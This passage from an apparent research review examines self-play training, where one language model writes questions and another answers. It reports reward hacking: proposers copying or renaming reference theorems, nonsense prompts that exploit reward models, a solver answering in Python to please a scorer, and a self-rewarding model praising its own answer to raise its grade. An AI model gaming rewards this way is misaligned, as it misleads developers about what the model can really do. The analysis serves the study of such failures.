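With one run each, the cosine averaged 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on mathematics late in training, while the inner product averaged 56.0% and 45.2%. The inner product led on mathematics until about step 160, then declined. One would expect this pattern if the proposer had begun to exploit gradient length, but nobody checked whether it had. Yang and colleagues also found that the cosine worked better in their coin-flip experiment and separated sound problems from corrupted ones more cleanly.

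The formula describes a step the solver never takes, because it uses the gradient for imitating a correct solution, while the solver learns by reinforcement learning. Using reinforcement-learning gradients for both the candidates and the reference seems to match the solver's training more closely, but it took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93 and gave lower accuracy, again with one run each.

### Gains over a difficulty reward

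The main experiment used Absolute Zero's programming loop and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The only change was the proposer's reward. Tasks the solver got right in some but not all attempts earned the cosine instead of 1 − *s*. The reference set was 32 problems with worked solutions from MATH's training set, and the proposer never saw them. The solver practised only on programs.

| Training | Coding average | Mathematics average | Runs |
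|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 | 1 |
| Proposer rewarded for difficulty | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 | 3 |
| Proposer rewarded by the cosine | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 | 3 |

The cosine reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The coding gain is more certain because the coding scores barely varied between runs. The mathematics scores varied so much that, with only three runs, the gain could be due to chance.

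Training only the solver gave a score of 48.0 on mathematics, about the same as the 47.7 with the difficulty reward. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty therefore seems to have added nothing there, much as training the proposer added little in the original Absolute Zero experiments.

The cosine reward also used information that the difficulty reward lacked. It steered the programming tasks towards ones that helped with 32 mathematics problems, so mathematics shaped the reward even though the solver didn't practise on it. The difficulty baseline was never run with the same 32 problems in some other form, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the gradient method and how much from the extra data.

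Calculating gradients also takes time. A full run with the cosine reward took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. After about 69 GPU-hours each, the cosine reward led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. At 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward was ahead on both.

*CompassPlay* also compares its method with a version of SOAR rebuilt for the same programming loop. After 20 rounds and 109 GPU-hours, that version scored 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on mathematics, lower than the untrained model. This is weak evidence against SOAR itself, because it comes from a single run with five departures from the original method, and Sundaram and colleagues allowed up to 200 rounds. The run still illustrates how coarse SOAR's reward is, since each round produced only two to four different reward values for 256 questions.

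### When the proposer copies the reference

The same method failed on theorem proving, in an experiment that used the 3,323 target theorems from Self-Guided Self-Play. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a related conjecture. The reference for scoring the conjecture was the gradient of that theorem's proof, rather than an outside reference set.

The easiest way to match a theorem's gradient is to restate the theorem. If the original is "$x^2 + 1 > 0$ for every real *x*", then "$y^2 + 1 > 0$ for every real *y*" has essentially the same proof, so the cosine similarity between their gradients is close to 1. But the solver learns almost nothing new from the second theorem.

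By iteration 75, 96% of the conjectures eligible for a reward were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt. A conjecture counted as a near-copy if it and the theorem shared more than 80% of the distinct symbols and words that appeared in either. With a difficulty reward, fewer than 1% were near-copies by iteration 40. In a separate check at iteration 39, 77.5% of the cosine-trained proposer's conjectures were exact copies apart from the names of theorems and variables.

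Bailey and colleagues also showed their proposer a target theorem, and it helped, probably because their targets were still unsolved. The solver usually fails every attempt at a copy of an unsolved theorem, so the proposer gets no reward for copying. The gradient method, by contrast, needs a proof to calculate the reference, so it used theorems the solver could already prove, and copies of those could pass the solve-rate check.

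To discourage copying, *CompassPlay* multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor:

$$r = \cos(g, g_{\text{ref}})\,(1 - J)$$

An exact copy has *J* = 1 and gets no reward. With this change, the share of near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150. Alignment and novelty both seem to matter. When the proposer's reward combined them, the solver had proved 13.6 more targets than with the difficulty reward, averaged over iterations 15 to 115. By the same measure, it had proved 3.1 more with alignment alone and 7.9 fewer with novelty alone.

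These are tiny differences between single runs. By iteration 150, the run with the combined reward had proved 2,031 targets and the run with the difficulty reward had proved 2,010. The paper emphasises that the combined reward reached the other run's final total with 40% fewer GPU-hours, but this reflects the same small lead. New proofs come slowly late in training, so 21 extra theorems can take many hours of computing to prove.

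The novelty factor can be gamed because it compares symbols, not meaning. Suppose a theorem uses 15 distinct symbols, three of which are variable names. If a copy renames those three, the two versions share 12 of their 18 combined symbols, so *J* falls from 1 to 0.67. With a cosine of 1, the copy earns 0.33, more than the 0.28 earned by a new theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and *J* = 0.3. Adding an unnecessary assumption with new symbols would lower *J* further.

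The proposer had not exploited renaming much by iteration 40. A comparison that adjusted for names found that 1.0% of its conjectures were exact copies and 4.5% were near-copies, while the ordinary comparison had flagged only 1.5%. The paper reports no such check for later iterations, and the ordinary comparison could miss a gradual shift towards renamed theorems.

Another option is to keep novelty out of the reward. *ANCORA* (2026), a self-play system for reasoning tasks that a program can verify, uses text similarity only to reject duplicates and guide its search. A proposer then gains nothing from making an accepted question look slightly more novel, though it could still learn to change questions just enough to pass the filter.

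### Hiding the reference and testing on something else

Keeping the reference out of the proposer's prompt is a simpler protection. The programming version of the cosine reward did this and used no novelty factor. SOAR does it too, partly because Sundaram and colleagues found in early trials that a proposer given example questions often just copied them.

The model may have seen the problems before, even if they are hidden from it now. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 60% on MATH's training problems but only 37% on its test problems, so Sundaram and colleagues suspected that it had already seen some of the training problems. They drew their hard problems from the official test set instead and split them into two new halves.

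Even a hidden reference set can't double as a test set, because training favours questions that improve the score on those problems. Some of the improvement may be luck or a narrow fit. If four groups of questions are all useless, and chance shifts each group's measured gain with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the four will appear to help by about one point on average. A system that keeps picking the best group can accumulate these false gains without the solver improving on any other problems.

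Yang and colleagues saw clear overfitting when they trained directly on their trusted AMC problems. Accuracy rose on those problems, but the gain did not carry over to other contests. Using the trusted set only to choose among other problems was much safer. On an arithmetic game, the model scored 33.8% on the trusted problems and 34.0% on separate test problems, with no sign of overfitting. However, they selected from a fixed pool. A proposer that writes new questions has far more freedom to fit the reference set, as the copied theorems show.

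The reference set also has to test the abilities that developers care about. Yang and colleagues warn that a trusted set from one kind of test can steer training away from the skills another kind requires. The set can be small, at least for a narrow skill. On the arithmetic game, ten trusted problems gave a test score of 32.7% and a hundred gave 34.0%, compared with 10.4% for random selection. Developers with a limited supply of trusted problems may therefore be able to use a few to guide training and keep the rest for testing.

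## Open-ended prompts scored by a reward model or a judging model

A reference set needs problems with trusted answers, but many requests, such as those for a resignation email or a travel plan, have no single right answer that a program can check. Developers usually score such responses with a *reward model*, a network trained on comparisons between pairs of responses to predict which one people would prefer. Some instead use a *judging model*, a general language model that follows written grading instructions. Both make mistakes, and a proposer that is rewarded based on their scores can learn to write prompts that trigger those mistakes.

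### Optimising against a reward model

Reward models become less reliable under optimisation even when people write all the prompts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The peak gold score varied predictably with the proxy's size.

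Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and found that combining several reward models can reduce the damage. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, review this work and add the effect of the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average improvement over the original model can't exceed

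$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *K* measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original's, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may make the responses worse. Because the logarithm grows very slowly, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 300,000 raises the limit by only a third, from 3.9σ to 5.2σ when *p* = 1. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, performance followed the predicted pattern closely.

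The bound assumes that prompts are independent of the preference data. A proposer can break this assumption because it chooses prompts using a reward model trained on those data. It may shift training towards prompts where the reward model scores responses inaccurately, so an amount of optimisation that is safe on ordinary prompts could be too much on these.

### eva: favouring prompts with a wide spread of scores

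Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe eva, an early system that used a reward model to decide which prompts to develop. Its proposer, which they call the creator, doesn't learn. It repeats three steps:

1. **Estimate.** The solver writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The prompt's weight is the gap between the highest score and the average. A version that rebuilds the prompt set only between rounds of training uses the gap between the highest and lowest scores.
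2. **Sample.** The creator draws prompts with probability proportional to their weights.
3. **Evolve.** The creator writes variations on the chosen prompts, and the solver trains on a mixture of old and new ones.

A large gap is meant to show that the solver can do much better than it usually does, but errors by the reward model also create gaps. Suppose four responses are equally good, and the reward model's scores contain random errors with standard deviation *e*. On average, the highest score will exceed the mean by about 1.03*e*. A prompt on which the errors are twice as large therefore gets twice the weight, even though the solver has nothing to learn from preferring one response to another. Evolved prompts return to the pool, so a feature that confuses the reward model can spread through selection even if the creator is not trained.

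Ye and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, mainly with the reward model ArmoRM-8B. They tested eva with six training methods. The main results come from DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions.

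| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 47.1% |
| DPO, one round on 10,000 prompts | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| DPO, second round on new human prompts | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| DPO, second round on eva's prompts | 60.1% | 55.4% |
| RLOO, 10,000 prompts | 52.6% | 54.2% |
| RLOO with eva, 30,000 prompts | 62.4% | 61.0% |
| RLOO, 60,000 prompts without eva | 62.7% | 62.9% |

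Eva's headline gains on Arena-Hard are from 51.6% to 60.1% with DPO and from 52.6% to 62.4% with RLOO, but both compare eva with a model that had less training. A second DPO round on new human prompts did about as well as one on eva's prompts, and RLOO with eva scored 57.3% when limited to 10,000 prompts. Eva's main benefit was needing fewer human prompts.

The weighting also explains only part of the DPO gain. When the creator randomly chose which prompts to evolve, the model reached 57.5%, so weighting the choice by the score gap added 2.6 points. On a test with 500 prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

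Arena-Hard's standard judge is a version of GPT-4 rather than ArmoRM, which supplied the training reward, and this helps guard against quirks peculiar to ArmoRM. But the two models are only partly independent, because ArmoRM learned in part from GPT-4's ratings, and they could share preferences for certain styles or for longer answers. On AlpacaEval, the second DPO round with eva raised the ordinary win rate from 51.7% to 55.5%, but the length-adjusted rate rose only from 55.0% to 55.4%, so most of that gain seems to reflect longer responses. Length may have helped on Arena-Hard too, since those figures are ordinary win rates. The RLOO result is more convincing because its length-adjusted rate also rose by nearly seven points.

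Ye and colleagues treat the reward model as a fixed oracle. They acknowledge that evolved prompts can move outside the range the reward model was built for, and suggest continuing to train it alongside the solver.

### Language Self-Play: rewarding the proposer for low scores

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses no human prompts. A single 3-billion-parameter Llama model writes a batch of requests as the proposer and answers each one several times as the solver. A reward model scores the answers. The solver learns to raise the average score for each request, *V*, while the proposer receives a reward of −*V*, which makes the game zero-sum.

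Unlike Absolute Zero's reward, this formula makes no exception for hopeless requests, so −*V* is highest when every answer is bad, even if the request makes no sense. To discourage meaningless requests, Kuba and colleagues penalised both roles for moving too far from the original model, but some runs still ended in what they call "adversarial nonsense". With a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code was clearly no help.

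The full version adds a quality score, *Q*. A frozen copy of the original model awards up to seven points, two for whether the request is clear and five for the response. Both roles receive this score, so the proposer now earns −*V* + *Q*. These invented scores show how it changes the proposer's incentive:

| Request | Average reward, *V* | Quality, *Q* | Zero-sum reward, −*V* | Full reward, −*V* + *Q* |
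|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 5 | 7 | −5 | 2 |
| Clear and hard | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Nonsense | −4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

With the quality score, the clear, hard request earns the most, instead of the nonsense request that earns the most in the zero-sum game. But this fix depends on the scale of the two scores. If the nonsense request had an average reward of −6, it would earn 7, again the most. The Guide in theorem proving avoids this problem by multiplying its score by the difficulty reward, so a score of zero cancels any reward for difficulty.

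Another flaw in the quality score is that none of its seven criteria measures whether the response is true. After 1,000 iterations, the proposer generated a request for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver's response described this as highly challenging, if not impossible, but then gave a tidy design. It stated that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is about 11 times. A judge that scores clarity, organisation and helpfulness could give such an answer most of the seven points.

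Kuba and colleagues report that the quality score let training continue effectively indefinitely. For comparison, they trained a model on Alpaca, a set of instructions that an older OpenAI model had written from a small number of human examples. They tested all the models on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compared each answer to one from the original Llama model. A model identical to the original would win about a third of the comparisons and tie another third.

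| Starting model | Training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | Reinforcement learning on Alpaca | 40.9% |
| Original Llama | Zero-sum self-play | 40.1% |
| Original Llama | Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% |
| Model already trained on Alpaca | Zero-sum self-play | 40.0% |
| Model already trained on Alpaca | Self-play with the quality score | 43.1% |

Self-play came close to matching training on Alpaca, which is impressive for a system that started with no prompts. The evidence that the quality score helped is weaker. Adding it improved the win rate by half a point when training started from the original model and by three points when it started from the model already trained on Alpaca. Most of the overall rise from 40.9% to 43.1% came from Vicuna, a set of 80 conversational questions similar to those the proposer writes. The win rate on Vicuna rose from 28.7% to 46.3%,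 which accounts for 14 of the roughly 18 additional wins across the whole test. Results got worse on Koala, a set of questions typical of chatbot users.

Kuba and colleagues got these results with a reward model made by the company Skywork. During development, they mostly used the OpenAssistant model, and found that higher rewards from it did not lead to higher AlpacaEval scores with any training method. This is a clear case of evaluator overfitting, which they could see only because they had a second evaluator. But they also learned from AlpacaEval that the Skywork model was more reliable, so AlpacaEval was no longer an entirely separate test of the final system.

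### G-Zero: replacing the judge with a hint

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove the judge in *G-Zero*. They argue that a fixed judge limits how far a model can improve and encourages it to exploit the judge's bias toward certain formats or long answers. Majority voting can't replace the judge on open-ended prompts, because two good emails, for example, rarely have the same wording.

In G-Zero, the proposer writes a request and a short hint. The solver first answers without the hint. The system then calculates how much less likely that answer would have been if the solver had seen the hint:

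$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right]$$

Here *q* is the request, *h* is the hint, $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the tokens of the unassisted answer, and π is the probability the solver assigns to each token. If the hint lowers every token's probability from 0.5 to 0.4, δ is about 0.22. A redundant hint barely changes the probabilities, so δ stays near zero. Huang and colleagues take a large δ to mean that the request is hard for the solver and that the hint supplies something the solver lacks.

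The proposer's reward is δ minus two penalties. The first subtracts 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond 200 in a hint, because a long hint can shift the solver's probabilities through length alone. A 500-character hint therefore loses 0.09, nearly twice the average δ of about 0.05 among the examples that enter training. The second is R-Zero's penalty for near-duplicate wording in questions, which does not reliably catch paraphrases.

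After the proposer is trained, the solver answers new requests with and without hints. DPO then trains the solver to prefer the hinted answer, with the aim that it will later write such answers without hints.

A hint can change an answer without improving it. "Reply in French" would make an English answer extremely unlikely and so produce a huge δ, as might a confident false statement. Huang and colleagues partly guard against this by training the solver only on the half of the examples with the lowest δ, because they expect the upper half to contain more hints that give away the answer. But the proposer's reward is still highest for the examples this filter tends to discard. The filter would also keep half of the examples in a round even if every hint were harmful.

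After one round, the filter made little difference to test scores, which averaged 34.96 with the lower half, 34.65 with no filter and 34.04 with the upper half.

The system has no outside judge, and its reward depends on the solver's own probabilities, which change as it trains. The main protection is therefore the assumption that hinted answers are usually better. Huang and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for an idealised version of the system, but its strength depends on that assumption, and their main experiments don't directly measure how often the assumption holds.

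They ran two rounds on two 8-billion-parameter models. The average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for a Qwen model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model. But on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, the only measure of open-ended conversation, the Qwen model's score fell from 8.94 to 8.47, while the Llama model's rose from 24.12 to 27.86. A separate 235-billion-parameter Qwen model judged this test, so the Llama model's gain is not just the system's score of its own outputs.

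Two rounds are too few to rule out drift. The typical δ was higher in the second round, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the proposer writing more demanding requests and hints for a stronger solver. But δ would also rise if the proposer had found better ways to disturb the solver's answers, so the increase could reflect either progress or reward hacking.

Using other models can also reduce reliance on a model's own judgement. *Co-RL* (Li, 2026) trains several models at once, with each one's reward coming from its peers. The models share no weights, and using different model families and sizes and rephrasing the questions made their errors less alike. Average scores on seven text-only benchmarks rose by 3.0% to 8.6%. This supports using different evaluators, but the experiments concern reasoning, where answers are easier to compare than essays or advice.

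### J-Zero: training the judge as well

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) keeps a judge and trains it alongside the proposer and solver. The proposer gets a higher reward when the judge gives the solver's answers low scores, with penalties for repetition and bad formatting. The solver trains on the requests whose answers received the most varied scores. The judge's errors can affect both rules, because answers can also get low or varied scores when the judge misinterprets the request.

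The judge could learn from its own rankings, but this might reinforce its biases. Chu and colleagues instead create pairs of answers and decide in advance which should be better, based on how each was produced:

- **Solver over proposer.** Both roles answer the same request, and the system labels the solver's answer as better because only the solver has trained to answer requests.
- **Divided over direct.** The proposer splits a request into smaller tasks, the solver answers each one, and the proposer combines the results. The system labels this combined answer as better than the solver's direct answer.

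The judge then learns to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score.

Two things anchor the judge. It starts as a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, so its initial preferences were learned outside the loop, even though the system is described as using zero data. The rules for labelling pairs also stay the same throughout training. But the first rule is not fully independent of the judge, because the solver has learned to produce answers that the judge scores highly. If the solver finds a trick that earns undeserved high scores, the system may label an answer containing the trick as better and train the judge to score such answers even higher.

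Chu and colleagues checked the labels with Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in training. It agreed with the first rule in 87.9% of pairs at the first iteration and in about 66% later, a drop they attribute to harder requests, on which both roles struggle. Agreement with the second rule was 21.1% at the first iteration, stayed below half for three iterations, and later reached 70% to 80%. The judge trains on equal numbers of labels from each rule, so by this measure about 55% of its first-iteration labels were right.

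The judge's accuracy nevertheless rose from 92.61% to 93.95% over ten iterations on RM-Bench, an independent test in which reward models pick the better of two responses. The largest gain, from 85.08% to 89.85%, was on hard pairs, where the better response is written more plainly than the worse one. On easy pairs, where the better response is also the more elaborate, accuracy fell from 97.40% to 96.66%. This is good evidence that the judge did not drift towards rewarding elaborate writing. But RM-Bench's examples are fixed while the solver keeps changing, so the benchmark could miss a new trick that the solver had developed for this judge.

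The table compares a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a frozen judge to the same model trained with a judge that learned. Checkable tests include mathematics, general reasoning and precise formatting instructions. Open-ended tests cover conversation, difficult requests and creative writing.

| Training | Checkable tests | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
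| Judge trained only on solver-over-proposer pairs | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Judge trained only on divided-over-direct pairs | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Judge trained on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |

With a frozen judge, the system still achieves most of the improvement on checkable tests and more than half of it on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues found that the frozen-judge version and the full system performed similarly for the first three iterations. The frozen-judge version then levelled off, while the full system kept improving through the tenth. They conclude that the solver had reached the limit of what a fixed judge could distinguish.

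The gains on checkable tests are the strongest evidence that the solver learned more than how to get high scores from its judge. Its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 6.67% to 15.83%, and style doesn't affect whether a numerical answer is correct. The open-ended gains are harder to interpret. The AlpacaEval score rose from 6.22 to 28.56, but training started from a base model that had not yet learned to behave as an assistant, and another Qwen model judged the results. When Chu and colleagues started from a Llama model that already followed instructions, the open-ended average rose only from 16.97 to 17.32.

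They also used these tests to decide when to stop training, ending it once the average on either group began to fall and reporting the checkpoint just before the decline. Choosing the checkpoint by its test scores makes the reported scores somewhat too high. Because training stopped when improvement did, the frozen-judge result doesn't show how badly the solver might have deteriorated with more training.

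### A model that sets its own rewards

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports a small experiment from October 2026 in which almost nothing outside the model constrained its reward. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter chat model, on 2,400 fixed prompts. Most were about the model itself, including its feelings and the risks of AI, and the others posed moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria to follow. In half of the runs, the grading question included a statement that the model was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, the question was only a request for a grade.

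The system rewarded the rating reply only for giving a valid number, so training did not directly encourage higher ratings. However, an answer could still receive a higher reward by influencing the rating that followed. In one run, the model learned to describe its own response as "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10".

Zhong repeated the training with 60 random seeds, 30 for each wording, and all 60 models ended up somewhat different. Some produced claims of human-like feelings, one produced answers in the voice of a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model's answers had always identified it as Qwen3.5. Afterwards, answers from different runs gave other identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

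GRPO may have amplified small, arbitrary differences in the ratings. The untrained model favoured high grades, giving 9 in 42 of the 71 replies that named a single number. If 15 answers in a group of 16 receive a 9 and one receives an 8, the lower-rated answer gets an advantage of −3.87, even if the one-point difference is arbitrary. The updated model also gives the later ratings, so an early arbitrary difference can change both the answers and how the model rates them. Zhong did not test this explanation.

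Zhong calls the work "mostly a toy project", with most design choices untested. Many trained models also answered yes to almost any question, so their claims of consciousness or feelings are poor evidence of a stable self-description, let alone of actual experience.

Every run used the same prompts in the same order, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model chooses them. It does show that a model grading itself without criteria can reach very different results from the same starting point. There was no comparison with a frozen grader, so it's unclear how much of that variation came from the grader changing. Repeating the runs with the original model supplying all the ratings would help measure this.

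## How to tell whether the model has really improved

Researchers often report the score of a run's best checkpoint, the saved copy of the model that scored highest on the test. Such scores, including those in J-Zero and *Self-Questioning Language Models*, tend to be too high because researchers use the same test to choose the checkpoint and to measure it.

### Four sets of questions

A system that chooses its own training questions makes several kinds of decision before anyone measures the result. Each kind needs its own data.

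| Set | What it decides | What a high score on it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | How the solver's weights change | The solver agrees with the evaluator |
| Reference set | Which questions earn a reward or enter training | Selection worked for these problems |
| Validation set | When to stop, and which settings and checkpoint to keep | The model is probably good, but the score is somewhat too high |
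| Held-out test | Nothing | The model is good at new questions of this kind |

Researchers should evaluate on the test set once, after they have settled every other choice. If they look at the score, change a setting and look again, the test set has become a second validation set. A system that scores questions only by solve rate has no reference set, so it needs only the other three sets.

Training and test problems are harder to keep apart when a model writes the training problems, because the proposer may reproduce a benchmark problem that it saw in its original training. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked their training problems against their tests by comparing identifiers and standardised text. That is enough for a fixed collection, but it would miss a test problem that a proposer had rewritten with new numbers.

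### What picking the best checkpoint costs

If a model's true accuracy is *p* and a test has *n* questions, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a run saves 15 equally good checkpoints, and the errors in their measured scores are independent and follow a bell curve. The highest score will then overstate the checkpoint's true accuracy by about 1.74 standard errors on average.

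| Test | True accuracy | Standard error | Average overstatement, best of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions | 10% | 5.5 points | 9.5 points |
| 500 questions | 80% | 1.8 points | 3.1 points |

A run that taught the model nothing could thus appear to raise its accuracy on a 30-question AIME from 10% to 19.5%. (The bell curve is only approximate for so few questions. An exact count gives about 10 points.)

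Real checkpoints are not independent. They answer the same questions, and neighbouring ones have nearly the same weights, so a test that happens to suit the model raises all of their scores together. That shared luck can't affect which checkpoint comes first. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation ρ, only the unshared part matters, and the overstatement becomes

$$1.74 \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

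With a correlation of 0.75, the figures in the table halve to 4.8 and 1.6 points. Averaging many attempts at each question also helps, because it removes much of the chance variation between checkpoints.

When researchers use validation scores to choose a checkpoint, the chosen checkpoint's validation score is biased, but nobody needs to report it. The checkpoint's test score is a fair estimate, because luck on the test played no part in the choice.

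### An untrained model that appears to learn

Evaluation can produce false gains even when nobody picks a checkpoint. Xu and colleagues measured the size of these gains by running a frozen Qwen3-8B model through the same evaluation as their trained models. This gives a *null*, the value each statistic takes when the model hasn't changed.

A frozen model answered each of 200 problems from MATH-500 twice, always choosing the likeliest next token. Its answers should have been identical, but it appeared to lose 9 problems it had solved and to learn 6 new ones. The main cause was batching, in which a server processes several requests together, changing the arithmetic very slightly. Between passes, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed when 64 requests ran at once, and 4 still changed when requests ran one at a time.

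A stronger claim is that self-training teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before. A common statistic counts a problem as newly reached if the original model failed every attempt and the trained model succeeds at least once. The frozen model "reached" 7 of the 25 problems (28%) that the original model had failed on every attempt, in a test on the 2025 and 2026 AIME with 128 attempts per problem.

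Rare successes can make a model seem to have learned to solve new problems when it hasn't improved. If its true solve rate on a problem is 0.5%, it has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts. If it then tries another 128 times without any training, it has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. Across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, the average rate of these false discoveries was 17.6%. Requiring two successes lowered the rate to 5.8%, but majority-vote training scored only 4.8% by that standard, so the statistic still couldn't distinguish training from no training.

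Xu and colleagues combined 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem. For each problem, they tested whether the trained model's solve rate was higher than chance could explain, correcting for the number of problems tested. When they treated each of the 11 evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model, the test showed no improvements.

They used this test to compare three forms of self-training against distillation, in which the model learns from a stronger model's solutions. All the methods drew from the same pool of training problems. The last column covers the 22 AIME problems that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

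| Source of the training signal | Change in AIME accuracy, by run | Rarely solved problems that improved, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions that match the majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own solutions that match the true answer | +1.8 | 2 |
| Majority vote used as a reward | +1.6 | 1 |
| Solutions from a stronger model | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

The gains from distilling the stronger model clearly hold up, but the claim that self-training lets the model solve new problems mostly does not. With majority-vote training, whether accuracy rose or fell depended on the random seed. The evidence is weaker for the ten problems that the original model never solved. Over three runs each, distillation improved five of them and majority-vote training improved two, too small a difference to rule out chance.

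The damage from self-training was easier to confirm. On 1,163 problems chosen to be near the edge of the model's ability, training with two of the methods made the model fail 88 and 106 problems it had been solving, compared with about 8 for the frozen model. The run with 106 losses also raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, so an average can rise even when a model stops solving many problems. Similarly, Pu and colleagues' average over several tasks hid a collapse.

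With majority voting as the reward, all three seeds ended with the model repeating itself until it hit the length limit. In the last round of one seed, the vote's accuracy on training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, while the share of test answers cut off at the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. A developer watching only the training statistics would have thought the model was getting better.

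These experiments used one model, three short rounds of training and problems from a fixed collection, so they don't rule out that a proposer can teach a solver something new. They do show that any claim that it has should be compared with repeated evaluations of the untrained model. This takes fairly little extra compute, since every experiment that starts from the same model already includes such an evaluation. Xu and colleagues found that four evaluations were too few for a reliable null and that about nine were enough for the statistic requiring two successes.

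### Improvement from random rewards

Testing a frozen model reveals noise in the evaluation, but not the effect of training on an uninformative reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that some models improve even when their rewards are random. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably, whether the model was rewarded at random or for matching wrong majority answers. The same rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

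Part of the explanation is a low starting score. The official chat template, the standard text placed around each question, sharply lowers the accuracy of the base Qwen models. Training makes Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate with the template, but much of this apparent gain only restores the score the untrained model gets without any template. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that changing the prompt format can substantially shift this model's baseline.

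Memorization also seems to matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the largest changes on MATH-500 and Minerva, two benchmarks it treats as contaminated, meaning the model probably saw their problems in its original training. Changes on LiveMathBench were marginal. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, but Llama and OLMo did not.

However, memory can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested saved versions of OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems and still found gains. They took one version from the end of the model's general training and another from soon after it began training on a more specialised mixture of data, and trained both on the same answers with the same coin-flip rewards. The later version improved more, so the effect depends on what the model has already learned. They suggest that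 random updates sometimes strengthen a useful habit that the model had but rarely used.

Their results also show why the best run is a poor summary. One run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, a gain far too large to be noise in the test. But it was the best of 16 runs, and the average gain in that group was 4.5 points.

R-Zero, Absolute Zero and many of the other systems described above were tested mainly on Qwen models. For these models, an improvement over the starting score is weak evidence that the chosen questions or their rewards were good. A fair comparison tests the untrained model with its best prompt format. It also includes several training runs of the same length with random rewards, because the result of a single run can vary widely. For claims about the proposer, researchers also need a run with an untrained proposer. In R-Zero, that run already achieved more than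 a third of the gain in mathematics.

### How close self-supervision comes to true labels

Training with random rewards shows how much a model can gain without information about correctness, and training on true answers shows how much more it could have gained. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which every person either always tells the truth or always lies. For example, A says, "B is a liar," and B says, "We both tell the truth." If B's statement were true, A would be truthful too, but A says B is a liar. So B is a liar and A is truthful.

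These puzzles work well here because a program can generate them, each has exactly one solution, and adding people makes them harder. Qi and colleagues had Gemma 3, a Google model, write several solutions to each puzzle and judge each solution several times. They then trained it with DPO to prefer the solutions it had judged correct over those it had judged wrong. For comparison, they ran the same training using the true answers instead of the model's judgments.

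All tests covered puzzles with two to eight people. Training used puzzles with two or three people, and the two-stage version then moved to four or five. In the rows marked "with revision", the model also rewrote its solutions in response to its own criticism.

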